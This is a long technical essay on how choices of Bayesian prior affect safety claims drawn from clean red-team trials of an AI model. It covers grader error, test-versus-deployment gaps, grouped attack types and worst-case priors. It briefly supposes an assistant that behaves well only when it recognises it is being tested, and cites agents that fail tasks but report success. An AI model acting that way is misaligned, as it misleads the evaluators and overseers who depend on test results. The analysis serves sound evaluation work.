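The undefined entry in the table comes from the Jeffreys prior, whose density in *p* is proportional to $p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$. Squaring it gives the Haldane prior, which makes the posterior after 300 clean trials improper, because the area under $p^{-1}(1-p)^{299}$ is infinite near zero. Kallioinen and colleagues mention that a posterior can become improper as α approaches 0, which weakens the prior, but they consider this harmless because they keep α close to 1. Here, strengthening the prior makes the posterior improper.

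Reweighting 4,000 draws from the original posterior would still give an estimate at α = 2, typically about 99.9%, which would rise slowly towards 100% with more draws. The Pareto diagnostic $\hat k$ should detect this problem, because the *k* it estimates is exactly α − 1 for this prior when α is above 1. *k* reaches the warning level of 0.7 at α = 1.7, before the posterior becomes improper at α = 2. At the default power of 1.01, *k* is only 0.01. An analyst who keeps α near 1 will avoid the problem but won't learn what happens when the prior changes substantially.

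### Straight-line predictions

Predicting the effect of a larger change in the prior from a derivative means extending a straight line. Giordano and colleagues limit this use of the derivative to a region where the result depends roughly linearly on the prior. The size of that region depends on how the prior is changed. The table compares the straight-line predictions for the running example with exact results.

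| Change to the uniform prior | Predicted confidence | Exact confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half a pseudo-failure fewer: Beta(0.5, 1) | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| One more pseudo-failure: Beta(2, 1) | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Two more pseudo-failures: Beta(3, 1) | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| 1% of probability moved just above 0.01 | 81.1% | 82.8% |
| 10% of probability moved just above 0.01 | −45% | 36% |
| 1% of probability moved to zero | 109.8% | 98.8% |

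If a tenth of a pseudo-failure is added to the prior, the straight-line estimate is accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point. If a whole pseudo-failure is added, the estimated loss is 9.4 points, but the true loss is 14.6. The curve gets steeper as *a* increases from 1, so the derivative understates the effect of a pessimistic change. It also overstates the benefit of an optimistic change.

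Contamination usually produces the opposite error, an overestimate of the change in confidence, because its effect levels off once the added component has gained weight in the posterior. For a 10% contamination, the local check predicts a confidence far below zero, which is impossible. The actual confidence is 36%, which is still low enough to undermine the claim. Moving 1% of the prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero also causes an overestimate, this time with a predicted confidence above 100%.

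So an analyst can't correct these predictions by always adding a margin in one direction. Gustafson uses derivatives to approximate the highest and lowest posterior results over all prior changes up to a given size. He allows the rise and the fall to have different slopes, and he proves that the approximation error shrinks faster than the size of the change. The proof doesn't establish how large the error is for any particular change.

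For linear contamination, the analyst can replace the straight-line approximation with the exact mixture formula given earlier, which needs no more inputs than the derivative. *Fast Measurements of Robustness to Changing Priors in Variational Bayes* (2016) defines the sensitivity at any contaminated share, not only at zero. In the running example, the slope for contamination just above 0.01 is −14.0 at a share of zero, −10.9 at 1%, and −2.5 at 10%.

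A change in *a* has no equally simple formula, but the analyst can reweight the draws for the full change instead of extending the slope. To move from the uniform prior to Beta(2, 1), the analyst weights each draw by *p*. With 4,000 independent draws, this estimates the exact value of 80.5% with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show that the claim fails, but only for that one alternative prior.

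The largest derivatives come from contaminating priors concentrated at a single point, and without restrictions on the contaminating prior, these derivatives need not shrink as data accumulate. *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures* (Sivaganesan, 1996) examines how such restrictions change the largest derivative of the posterior mean of one unknown. If the contaminating prior's density can't exceed a fixed ceiling, the derivative shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the density's steepness is also limited, it shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. In a published discussion of the paper, Fabrizio Ruggeri attributed the problem to the set of priors rather than the derivative.

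In the running example, whoever chooses the ceiling largely determines how serious the warning looks. The steepest fall is −14.0 without a ceiling, −12.1 with a ceiling of 1,000, −4.4 with a ceiling of 100, and −0.46 with a ceiling of 10. The ceiling of 100 allows all the added probability to lie between 1% and 2%.

A ceiling also brings back the dependence on scale. A ceiling of 100 on the density in *p* corresponds to a ceiling of about 1 on the density in log-odds near *p* = 1%, but 25 near *p* = 50%. The earlier remedy of stating a range of suspected failure rates needs no ceiling.

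### A small shift can cross the pass mark

The distance behind *D* compares two cumulative curves along their whole length, but a safety claim depends on whether the curve is at least 95% high at one failure rate, 0.01. When the original height there is close to 95%, a shift too small to trigger a warning can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a developer has 270 clean trials and a Beta(1, 31) prior, perhaps from 30 clean trials on an earlier version. The posterior is Beta(1, 301), as in the running example, and the claim passes at 95.1%. The prior supplies about 10% of the clean trials, so *D* for the prior is about 0.042, which is below the 0.05 threshold. Lowering α to 0.9 turns the prior into Beta(1, 28). The posterior mean rises only from 0.331% to 0.334%, but posterior confidence drops just below 95% and the claim fails.

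The assistant is hardly more dangerous at 94.996% than at 95.1%, and a reviewer might fairly say the problem is the pass mark. But if the safety case uses a fixed pass mark, the people writing it need to know that a 10% cut in the strength of the prior changes the outcome, and they can't learn that from the value of *D*.

*D* can also stay high when the conclusion is secure. Under Beta(2, 2), the prior's *D* is about 0.19 after both 300 and 1,000 clean trials, because a longer clean run does not reduce the relative effect of pseudo-failures. After 1,000 trials, posterior confidence in the claim is 99.95%, and doubling the prior's power lowers it only to 99.7%. The high *D* is still a correct warning about the posterior as a whole, because the estimated failure rate depends on the prior.

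Kallioinen and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in real data. They modelled whether the target bacteria were present in 220 observations of 50 children with middle ear infections, and changed the prior on a parameter that controls how much children differ from one another. Under a prior they considered unreasonable, the check flagged that parameter (*D* = 0.10) but not the model's intercept (*D* = 0.01). Yet the intercept's posterior mean was 2.63 under this prior and 3.80 under their original one, a gap of about 1.5 of the original posterior standard deviations. The estimated chance that the bacteria were absent in a typical untreated child at the start was 6.7% under the unreasonable prior and 2.2% under the original.

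The warning about the other parameter would have led a careful analyst to look further, though someone who checked only the intercept would have found nothing. Kallioinen and colleagues stress that a local change may be too weak to move every result but can still reveal a possible problem.

Kallioinen and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in a model of head acceleration during a simulated motorcycle crash. The predictions for around 20 milliseconds after impact were sensitive to their first prior. Widening one prior removed this sensitivity, but all four parameters still had a prior *D* of at least 0.12. They advise analysts to check the specific results that matter to them, because none of these parameters has a clear interpretation by itself.

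A sensitivity check for a safety claim should track posterior confidence. The package manual, *Prior Diagnostics and Sensitivity Analysis* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2024), describes a `prediction` argument that adds quantities to the draws, such as an indicator of whether *p* is below the limit. The indicator's average is the posterior confidence, so the analyst can plot it against α to see whether it crosses 95%. The plot also marks a band of two standard errors on either side of the original estimate. This doesn't widen the set of priors, so a uniform prior in *p* still gives a flat line.

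### Few draws lie beyond the limit

When posterior confidence is close to 100%, very few draws lie above the limit, and those draws contain almost all the information about how the claim might fail. Stan keeps 4,000 draws by default. In the running example, about 194 of them would lie above 0.01 at 95.1% confidence, but only about 4 would at 99.9%.

Even 194 draws are too few to settle this claim. If the draws are independent, the estimate of posterior confidence has a standard error of 0.34 percentage points, but the claim passes by only 0.14 points. About one fit in three would put confidence below 95%, although the exact answer is above it. It would take about 88,000 independent draws for the margin to equal two standard errors, and more with MCMC, because successive draws are usually correlated. The beta-binomial model has an exact formula and doesn't need draws, but a larger model with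 a result this close to the pass mark would have the same problem.

After 1,000 clean trials under the uniform prior, a fit would contain 0.17 draws above the limit on average, and about 84% of fits would contain none. In those fits, reweighting the draws would always give an estimated confidence of exactly 100%, so the estimated sensitivity to every change of prior would be zero. For example, reweighting the draws for a Beta(10, 10) prior would give 100%, whereas a refit gives about 57%.

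The Pareto diagnostic would flag the change to Beta(10, 10), because the weights would be extremely uneven. It would not flag the usual 1% change in α, which leaves the weights nearly equal. The diagnostic depends only on the weights, not on whether any draws lie above the limit. The standard error band doesn't help either. If every draw has the value 1, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

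Having no posterior draws above the limit is like having no failures in a safety test, so the rule of three applies. If none of 4,000 independent draws lies above the limit, the posterior probability there could still be as high as about 3/4,000, or 0.075%. This bounds the error in the original posterior confidence, but it doesn't bound the confidence under another prior, which might give the region above the limit much more weight.

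More draws improve the estimate of the probability that the failure rate exceeds the limit, but the number needed rises as that probability falls. To estimate it to within about 10% of its value, an analyst needs about 2,000 independent draws when the probability is 5% and about 100,000 when it is 0.1%. After 1,000 failure-free trials under the uniform prior, the analyst needs more than 2 million.

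It can take less computation to fit the model under a more pessimistic prior and reweight towards the optimistic one. With 300 clean trials, a fit under Beta(2, 2) puts about 773 of 4,000 draws above the limit. Reweighting those draws to the uniform prior gives a *k* of 0.5, which is below the warning level of 0.7. The method fails if the two priors are too far apart. A fit under Beta(10, 10) would produce almost no draws at the very low failure rates that are most probable in a fit under the uniform prior, and those few draws would dominate the estimate. Comparing priors that far apart requires a separate fit for each.

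## What if the data cannot separate the failure rate from other unknowns?

Every check so far has varied the prior for the failure rate, *p*, while assuming that the 300 results were scored correctly. But a person or another language model grades each trial, and graders make mistakes. The number of recorded failures therefore depends on both the assistant's failure rate and the grader's error rate, and the trial data may not be enough to separate the two.

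Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. A parameter is weakly identifiable if the data barely distinguish between its values. It is partially identifiable if even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a range, in which case the prior determines how probability is distributed within that range.

### A grader that misses failures

Suppose an automated grader never raises a false alarm but catches only a fraction *d* of real failures, its detection rate. It flags a trial with probability *pd*, so the likelihood of 300 trials without a flag is

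$$(1-pd)^{300}.$$

The expected test results depend only on the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the grader catches. If an assistant fails 1% of the time and the grader catches half the failures, the results are the same on average as for an assistant that fails 0.5% of the time with a perfect grader.

If the detection rate *d* is known and the prior for *p* is uniform, posterior confidence in the running example is almost exactly $1-(1-0.01d)^{301}$. Perfect detection gives the original 95.1%, and 50% detection gives 77.9%. The original margin was so thin that the claim fails even if the grader misses only one failure in a hundred, because confidence drops to 94.995%, just below the required 95%.

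Varying only the prior for *p* will not reveal this problem, because leaving *d* out of the model means assuming that *d* is 1. The claim passed under three of the four priors compared earlier when detection was perfect, but it fails under all four when detection is 50%. The highest posterior probabilities for the claim, from Jeffreys and Beta(1, 99), are then only about 92%.

Changing one assumption at a time can also mislead. A Beta(1, 99) prior and a perfect grader give 98.2%. Switching only the prior to uniform gives 95.1%, and lowering only detection to 70% gives 95.5%, so the claim holds after either change. Making both changes gives 87.9%.

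### Why more trials don't help

If everyone agreed that the detection rate *d* was exactly 50%, the developer could compensate by getting 597 clean trials instead of 298. But *d* is usually unknown too.

With a uniform prior on *d* as well as *p*, posterior confidence after 300 clean trials is only 27%. It rises to 46% after 3,000 and 68% after a million. Reaching 95% would take more than 10³⁹ trials. Confidence rises this slowly because the clean results could come from a grader that catches almost nothing rather than a safe assistant, and a uniform prior on *d* gives that possibility non-negligible weight.

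Suppose so many trials have been run that the grader's flag rate is known to be exactly 0.4%. The failure rate *p* could then be anything from 0.4%, if the grader catches every failure, to 100%, if it catches one in 250. It is below 1% only if the detection rate *d* is above 40%. With a uniform prior on *p*, confidence that *p* is below 1% is 17% if the prior on *d* is uniform from 0 to 1, 76% if it is uniform from 0.3 to 1, and 100% if it is uniform from 0.5 to 1. More trials of the same kind would not change these figures.

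Evidence about *d* itself helps. If the developer gives the grader 20 responses that humans have confirmed as failures, and it catches all 20, confidence after the original 300 clean trials rises from 27% to 94.3%. Another 14 clean trials would then bring it to 95%. These figures assume that the grader catches the assistant's own failures as reliably as it caught those 20.

### How evaluators model their graders

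*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Security Institute, presents a framework for estimating a grader's bias and the system's performance in the same analysis. It uses Bayesian regression models in which a score depends on who graded the answer and which model wrote it. The examples use simulated data. In the simplest, a human expert and an automated grader each score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10, and the analysis correctly finds that the automated grader is stricter. Later examples add more graders, test whether graders favour answers from their own model family, and measure preferences for long answers.

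This works because both a human and the automated grader scored the answers. In the simplest model, the automated grader's average level on an underlying scale is β₀ + β₁ and the human's is β₀ − β₁. Dubois and colleagues give both parameters a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes the sum and the difference independent. Without the human scores, the data would inform only the sum, so the human's level would keep exactly its prior distribution, however many answers the automated grader scored.

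Human grades are expensive, so evaluators often combine a few of them with many automated ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) jointly estimates the failure rate and the automated judge's detection and false-alarm rates. It uses a small set of responses with both human and automated labels, and a much larger set with automated labels only. The method starts from uniform priors and uses the small set to calculate a 75% credible interval for each of the judge's two rates. It then requires the final estimates of those rates to stay inside the intervals.

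On a data set of toxic comments, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. A version that lets the judge's accuracy vary with its stated confidence reduced it by up to about 23%. On SafeRLHF, a data set about unsafe responses, the same version reduced the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce.

The method accepts some bias in exchange for less random error. Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the analyst fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values. The random error shrinks as data accumulate but the bias stays, so with enough data the unconstrained estimate becomes more accurate. They also prove that when failures are rare, errors in the assumed false-alarm rate bias the estimate most. At a 1% failure rate, such an error biases the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error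 in the detection rate.

A formula in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes the reason clear. If *f* is the false-alarm rate, a limit *L* on the true failure rate corresponds to a limit on the flag rate of

$$f + (d-f)L.$$

If a judge detects 90% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate, a failure rate at the 1% limit produces a flag rate of 5.85%. If the false-alarm rate were actually 4%, the estimated failure rate would be off by more than one percentage point, which exceeds the limit itself.

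By contrast, a run with no flags shows that false alarms are rare, since a judge prone to them would have flagged something, but it doesn't show that the judge detects real failures. The small human-labelled set may not show this either. If failures occur 1% of the time, 100 randomly chosen responses will contain one failure on average and often none. With none, the interval for the detection rate comes entirely from the uniform prior and runs from 12.5% to 87.5%. Across that range, confidence in the running example goes from 31% to 93%.

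The developer could add known failures from elsewhere, but a judge that catches those may still miss the assistant's own failures. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so evaluators cannot generally assume that rates measured on one agent hold for another. Its protocol corrects for judge error only where the calibration data cover the system under test, and otherwise reports a range of possible values.

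*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that fail a task but report success. Judges rated these runs as less failure-like than runs in which the agent admitted failing. In one set of tests, giving GPT-4o a checklist for recognising this kind of failure from the agent's actions raised its score from 0.394 to 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A grader calibrated on obvious failures could therefore have a high measured detection rate and still miss failures that look like successes.

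The type of error also depends on the model behind the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran the same five judging methods on two models and examined the cases they persistently got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 errors were successful runs marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failed runs marked as successes. Marking failures as successes is far worse for a safety claim because it makes a clean record easier to get.

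Sometimes even a careful human cannot tell what the right label was. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, that does not show that braking was necessary, so assessors have to work out what would have happened without it. They say their analysis leaves out this uncertainty about labels.

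### The gap between testing and deployment

Even with a perfect grader, the trials only measure how the assistant behaves in testing. The safety claim is usually about deployment, where the failure rate may be different. An analyst can represent this difference with another parameter, *r*, the ratio of the failure rate in deployment to the rate in testing, but the trials provide no information about *r*. If *r* is 2, the claim holds only if the test failure rate is below 0.5%, and confidence falls to 77.9%, the same as for a grader that misses half the failures.

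When the gap between the test and deployment failure rates is a fixed ratio, more clean trials eventually make up for it. More trials may not be enough if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test, a possibility that Clymer and colleagues' safety case has to rule out separately. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant always behaves well when tested, whatever it does in deployment. The reviewer's prior for the deployment failure rate is Beta(1, 99) whether or not the assistant behaves this way.

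After 300 clean trials, the reviewer's confidence that the deployment failure rate is below 1% is 87%, compared with 98.2% without this suspicion. After 3,000 clean trials, it falls to 71%. A longer clean run makes the reviewer more suspicious because a model that hides its failures always produces a clean test, while one that doesn't has only a 3% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure under Beta(1, 99). Even an initial suspicion of 2.5% would make the claim fail after 300 trials.

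A reviewer who thought the assistant might be free of failures would not become suspicious so quickly. Suppose the reviewer assigns 50% probability to a flawless assistant, 10% to one with hidden failures, and 40% to an honest model with a Beta(1, 99) failure rate. Clean trials then rule out most of the last group, but they cannot separate a flawless assistant from one that only looks flawless in tests, because both would pass every test. The odds between those two stay at five to one, and confidence in the claim never reaches 95%.

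*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum essay about estimates of AI catastrophe, uses the econometrics term "partial identification" for this situation. It concludes that precise probabilities for such events mostly reflect the assessor's starting framework. That conclusion is too strong for an assistant already in use, because a developer can look for observations that would distinguish a flawless assistant from one that hides its failures, for example by checking a random sample of real conversations.

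### Trials that come in groups

Red-team attempts also tend to fall into types. If the 300 trials consist of 50 attempts with each of six attack types, they provide a lot of evidence about those six types and less about a seventh. A hierarchical model represents this by giving each type its own failure rate and assuming that these rates come from a common distribution. The safety claim is then about the mean of that distribution, μ, which is the average failure rate across all types, including those nobody has tried.

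One version draws each type's rate from Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν). The number ν controls how alike the types are, with a larger ν meaning less variation. When μ is small, *m* clean trials of one type are worth about

$$\nu\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{\nu+i}$$

independent trials. The table shows posterior confidence that μ is below 0.01 after all 300 trials come back clean, with a uniform prior on μ.

| ν | Standard deviation between types if μ is 1% | Equivalent independent trials | Posterior confidence |
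|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 0 | 300 | 95.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 244 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 110 | 67% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 27 | 24% |
| Each type always fails or never does | 9.9% | 6 | 7% |

The trials can't show which row applies, because six groups without failures have no variation to measure. If anything, the results favour the pessimistic rows. An analyst who initially gave equal probability to ν = 1, 10 and 100 would give ν = 1 a probability of 74% after the trials, because a run without failures is most likely when failures are concentrated in a few types that the test missed. Overall confidence would be 37%.

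Testing more attack types reduces the problem. With ν = 10, spreading the same 300 trials over 60 attack types, five attempts each, raises confidence from 67% to 92%. Running 3,000 trials on the original six types raises it only to 91%.

The AI Security Institute also has a general framework for grouped results, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It fits hierarchical models that use results from one domain to help estimate the others, which is called partial pooling. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions, whereas the hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains.

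With thousands of answers, the priors hardly affect those estimates, but they would matter a great deal in the running example. Luettgau and colleagues work in log-odds and give the overall mean a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, along with a smaller extra term. Under that normal prior alone, the probability that the failure rate is below 1% is about two in a million. After 300 trials without a failure, that probability would be only 26%.

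Their prior for variation between domains errs in the other direction because it is too narrow. It is half-normal with scale 0.1, which puts 95% of its probability below about 0.2. Even at 0.2, if the typical attack type had a 1% failure rate, about two thirds of types would fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. A developer who copied this prior into a safety case would be assuming that all attack types have nearly the same failure rate.

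These priors are for a capability benchmark, and nobody has proposed them for rare failures. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior and judges whether they look plausible. This check would quickly show that the first prior is unsuitable for a safety-trained assistant. It would be less useful for the second, since an analyst may have no idea how much untried attack types differ.

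The choice of groups is a further assumption. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' model for language model reliability treats broad domains as independent and the subdomains within each as related. They suggest, for example, that coding and law require different enough skills to count as independent. On that assumption, a clean record in coding does not lower the estimated failure rate in law.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, determines the groups from the text of the prompts. It converts each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, clusters similar prompts, and assumes that all prompts in a cluster share one success rate. The number of clusters is unknown and has a broad prior, with a mean of about half the number of prompts.

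They tested the model on four sets of attack prompts against two small language models, running each prompt 25 times. Its prediction error was 4% to 73% lower than that of simpler methods. The model also estimated that treating all prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same factors applied to the running example, its 300 trials would be equivalent to between 54 and 231 independent ones, and confidence would be between about 42% and 90%.

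To check their priors, Llewellyn and colleagues refitted the model with different priors for the number of clusters and for the success rates. Only particularly informative priors changed the results much. But they had deliberately chosen attacks that sometimes succeed, so their check gives little evidence of how much the prior matters in a test with no failures.

Their model would overestimate the failure rate in that case, because each cluster's separate uniform prior adds a pseudo-failure. If 300 trials without a failure formed 150 clusters of two, the posterior for each cluster would be Beta(1, 3) and the estimated average failure rate would be 25%. Their comparisons show a milder version of this effect. For prompts that tempt a model to invent JavaScript packages, the raw success rate of the attacks on one model was 4%, and giving every prompt a separate uniform prior raised the estimate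 to 7%.

Correlation can also occur between successive trials instead of within groups. Researchers have bounded its effect with conservative Bayesian inference, in which they look for the least favourable prior.

### Which priors to power-scale

A hierarchical model has priors at several levels, and power-scaling all of them gives confusing results. Kallioinen and colleagues advise scaling only the top level. If θ stands for the group rates and φ for the parameters that govern them, the scaled prior should be

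$$p(\theta\mid\phi)\,p(\phi)^{\alpha}.$$

Scaling *p*(θ | φ) as well would affect θ twice, directly and through φ. The two effects can work against each other, depending on how the analyst wrote the model.

This can go wrong in a normal model for six attack types. Let each type's log-odds of failure be normal with mean *m* and standard deviation σ. Raising that density to the power α narrows it, as intended, but also leaves a factor of $\sigma^{1-\alpha}$ for each type, which acts as an extra prior on σ. With six types and α = 2, the combined factor is $\sigma^{-6}$, which grows so fast near σ = 0 that the posterior is no longer a proper distribution.

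An analyst could also write this model with each type's parameter as *m* plus σ times a standard normal variable. Power-scaling the priors for those standard normal variables leaves no extra factor, so the check gives a different result even though the beliefs are the same. Scaling only the priors for *m* and σ avoids both problems.

*Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) takes a similar approach in a study of young psychiatric inpatients with autism. It scales the top-level priors but not those for individual observation sessions, because the session parameters are not of primary interest. The main parameter had a prior sensitivity of 0.001 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.38.

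Likelihood sensitivity can show the value of more trials within the existing groups, but not the value of new groups, because scaling the likelihood only multiplies the trials in each group. Raising the likelihood to the power 10, for example, treats each group's 50 clean trials as 500. For the six attack types with ν = 10, this raises confidence from 67% to 91%. Testing ten times as many attack types, with 50 clean trials each, would raise it to more than 99.99%.

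### Prior checks as a test of identifiability

A local sensitivity measure can sometimes reveal an identifiability problem. *Sensitivity Analysis for Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Roos, Martins and colleagues, 2015) changes the prior for one parameter by a small fixed distance and divides the distance that parameter's posterior moves by the distance the prior moved. It tries every direction of change within the prior's family and reports the largest ratio, without refitting the model. If the data contain no information about a parameter, its posterior equals its prior and the ratio is 1, while a well-identified parameter has a ratio far below 1.

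They applied the measure to lip cancer rates in 56 Scottish counties. Some of their models attributed the differences between counties to independent random variation, some to a spatial pattern in which neighbouring counties have similar rates, and some to both. For the parameter that controls the independent variation, the ratio was about 0.24 when the model left out the spatial pattern and nearly 1.6 when the model included both. The data could show how much the counties differed but could hardly show how much of the difference came from each source.

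The check found the problem because the model included both explanations, each with its own prior. It would have found nothing if the analyst had fixed one of them in advance, as the running example does with the grader's detection rate. Roos and colleagues also concede that changing one prior at a time can miss a result that depends on several priors together.

Stable results across priors don't prove that the parameters are identified, either. Olayinka's *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) studies how often an AI system that detects cell nuclei would agree with a new human reader. Five readers labelled 1,144 locations on slides from five patients. Since the readers often disagree, Olayinka does not treat any one reader's labels, or the consensus, as the truth.

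One model uses only the readers' responses to predict what a new reader would say, and estimates agreement at 52.8%. A second model assumes that some nuclei are easier for both humans and AI to detect, and estimates agreement at 57.9%. When Olayinka refitted the second model with weaker and stronger priors, its estimates varied by about 0.54 percentage points. Switching models changed the estimate by about five points, nearly ten times as much.

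Other assumptions mattered even more. Leaving out one patient's slide at a time gave estimates from 49.9% to 64.6% for labels made without AI suggestions. Allowing the AI and the readers to agree more or less often than shared difficulty alone would explain gave estimates from 42.0% to 62.9%.

Olayinka concludes that the agreement estimate is robust to the priors examined, but that this does not show that the model's hidden components are uniquely identified. The strength of the AI's link to shared difficulty and the variation between locations had a posterior correlation of −0.68, so a higher value of one could offset a lower value of the other with little effect on the fit. A combined quantity can be stable even when its parts are not, which is reassuring if the safety claim is about the combination. In the grader example, the trials determine the combination *pd*, but the claim is about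 *p*.

Olayinka also ran the models on simulated data, where the correct answer was known. In one scenario, the link between the AI and the readers differed between labels made with and without AI suggestions. Neither model allowed for this. Over 100 simulated data sets, the models' 95% intervals for the difference in agreement between the two kinds of label never contained the true value.

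## Can a worst case over many priors give a better answer?

A global analysis considers a whole set of priors, Γ, instead of a few alternatives or small changes. If *C*(π) is the posterior confidence under the prior π, the global sensitivity is the range

$$\max_{\pi \in \Gamma} C(\pi) - \min_{\pi \in \Gamma} C(\pi).$$

A safety claim depends mainly on the lower end of the range. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) distinguishes robustness (how large the gap is) from conservatism (whether the worst value in the set is still acceptable).

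### The set of priors carries the argument

The table shows the range of posterior confidence for several sets of priors in the running example, which has 300 clean trials and a limit of 0.01.

| Set of priors | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The four priors compared earlier | 80.7% | 98.6% |
| Uniform, with up to 1% of its probability moved anywhere | 82.8% | 98.8% |
| Beta(*a*, *b*) with *a* and *b* each between 1 and 3 | 58.5% | 95.2% |
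| Any prior with half its probability at or below 0.001 | 93.8% | 100% |
| Any prior with 63% of its probability below 0.01 | 63% | 100% |
| Any prior at all | 0% | 100% |

The trials are the same in every row, so the results differ only because the sets of priors differ. A reported worst case is therefore of very little use unless the set is stated too. The last row also shows that no test result can support a claim by itself, because if a prior rules out safe systems, no trial result can change that.

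The third row is a strange set of beliefs, although it looks cautious, because it includes Beta(3, 1), under which the system probably fails most of the time, but excludes the Jeffreys prior. The fourth row imposes no shape on the prior and uses only one belief, which a developer could try to justify with evidence.

### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) builds its sets of priors as in the fourth row. The assessor states a few beliefs that evidence can support, then finds the lowest posterior confidence that any prior satisfying them would give. Reliability researchers developed the method for safety-critical software, such as the shutdown systems of nuclear plants.

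Suppose the developer specifies only a probability θ that *p* is at most ε, where ε is smaller than the limit *L* in the claim. In the running example, ε could be 0.001 and *L* is 0.01. The likelihood of *n* clean trials, $(1-p)^n$, falls as *p* rises. The prior that gives the lowest posterior confidence while remaining consistent with the developer's belief distributes probability as follows.

1. The share θ has to stay at or below ε. It supports the claim least where the likelihood is lowest, so the opponent puts all of it at ε.
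2. Any probability between ε and *L* would also support the claim, so the opponent puts none there.
3. The remaining share, 1 − θ, goes above *L*. It does most damage where the likelihood is highest, so the opponent puts all of it just above *L*.

The lowest posterior confidence is therefore

$$C_{\min} = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-L)^n}.$$

| Prior confidence θ that *p* ≤ 0.001 | Worst case after 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% |
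|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.7% | 569 |
| 50% | 93.8% | 326 |
| 90% | 99.3% | 83 |

In each row, the trials multiply the odds on the claim by $(0.999/0.99)^{300}$, or about 15. This ratio measures how strongly 300 clean trials favor a failure rate of 0.1% over a rate of 1%, so the opponent has reduced a question about a whole distribution to a comparison of two rates. Kaur uses the same kind of ratio to define the evidential ceiling.

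"Conservative" here means taking the worst case consistent with the developer's stated belief, so a strong belief can still greatly reduce the testing required. A developer with 90% prior confidence needs only 83 clean trials, compared with 298 under the uniform prior. The uniform prior itself puts only 0.1% of its probability at or below 0.001. If a developer committed only to that feature of the prior, the worst-case confidence in the claim after 300 clean trials would be 1.5% instead of 95.1%. The rest of the uniform prior's support for the claim comes from its shape, which nobody claimed to have evidence for.

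Testing can raise the worst-case confidence only if ε is below *L*, so developers need prior evidence for a stricter claim than the one they hope to establish. If the developer states a belief only about the limit itself, such as 63% confidence that *p* is below 0.01, the opponent can put 63% of the probability just below 0.01 and 37% just above it. Clean trials are almost equally likely at both rates, so the posterior confidence stays at 63% however many trials are run. If the belief is stated at 0.005 instead, 300 clean trials multiply the odds by 4.5, and if it is stated at 0.001, they multiply the odds by 15.

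### Road tests of driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues proposed this form of CBI in their study of road testing. They imagined a company that aims to make its cars a hundred times as safe as human drivers, and asked how far the cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as humans. The worst-case answer is 69 million miles if the company starts out 90% confident that it has met its goal, and 476 million if it starts out 10% confident. By the formula above, the classical figure of 275 million miles corresponds to prior confidence of almost exactly 50%.

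The 90% prior belief has to rest on evidence other than the road tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, or verification of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning. They concede that nobody has worked out how to justify beliefs strong enough for the reliability now wanted from driverless cars. Their calculation also assumes that each mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. However far the cars drive, the method never supports a claim stricter than the company's goal, because the favourable share of the worst-case prior can always sit exactly at the goal.

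Their theorem also covers tests with failures, which make the worst case much harsher. After a failure, the likelihood is close to zero for a nearly perfect system, because such a system would hardly ever have failed. The worst-case prior therefore puts the favourable share θ at the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per million billion miles. After one death, showing a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under the uniform prior.

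The floor can matter more than any other input. In the running example, suppose the developer is 90% confident that *p* is at most 0.001, and one of the 300 trials fails. Worst-case confidence is then 15% with a floor of one failure in 100,000 trials, but 1.8% with a floor of one in a million. The uniform prior gives about 80%. A developer may have chosen the floor without much thought, since it has no effect until a trial fails.

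### Doubts about independence

The same approach can take in doubts about the statistical model. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, add a parameter λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals *p*, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures tend to come in runs. The probability of *n* clean trials is

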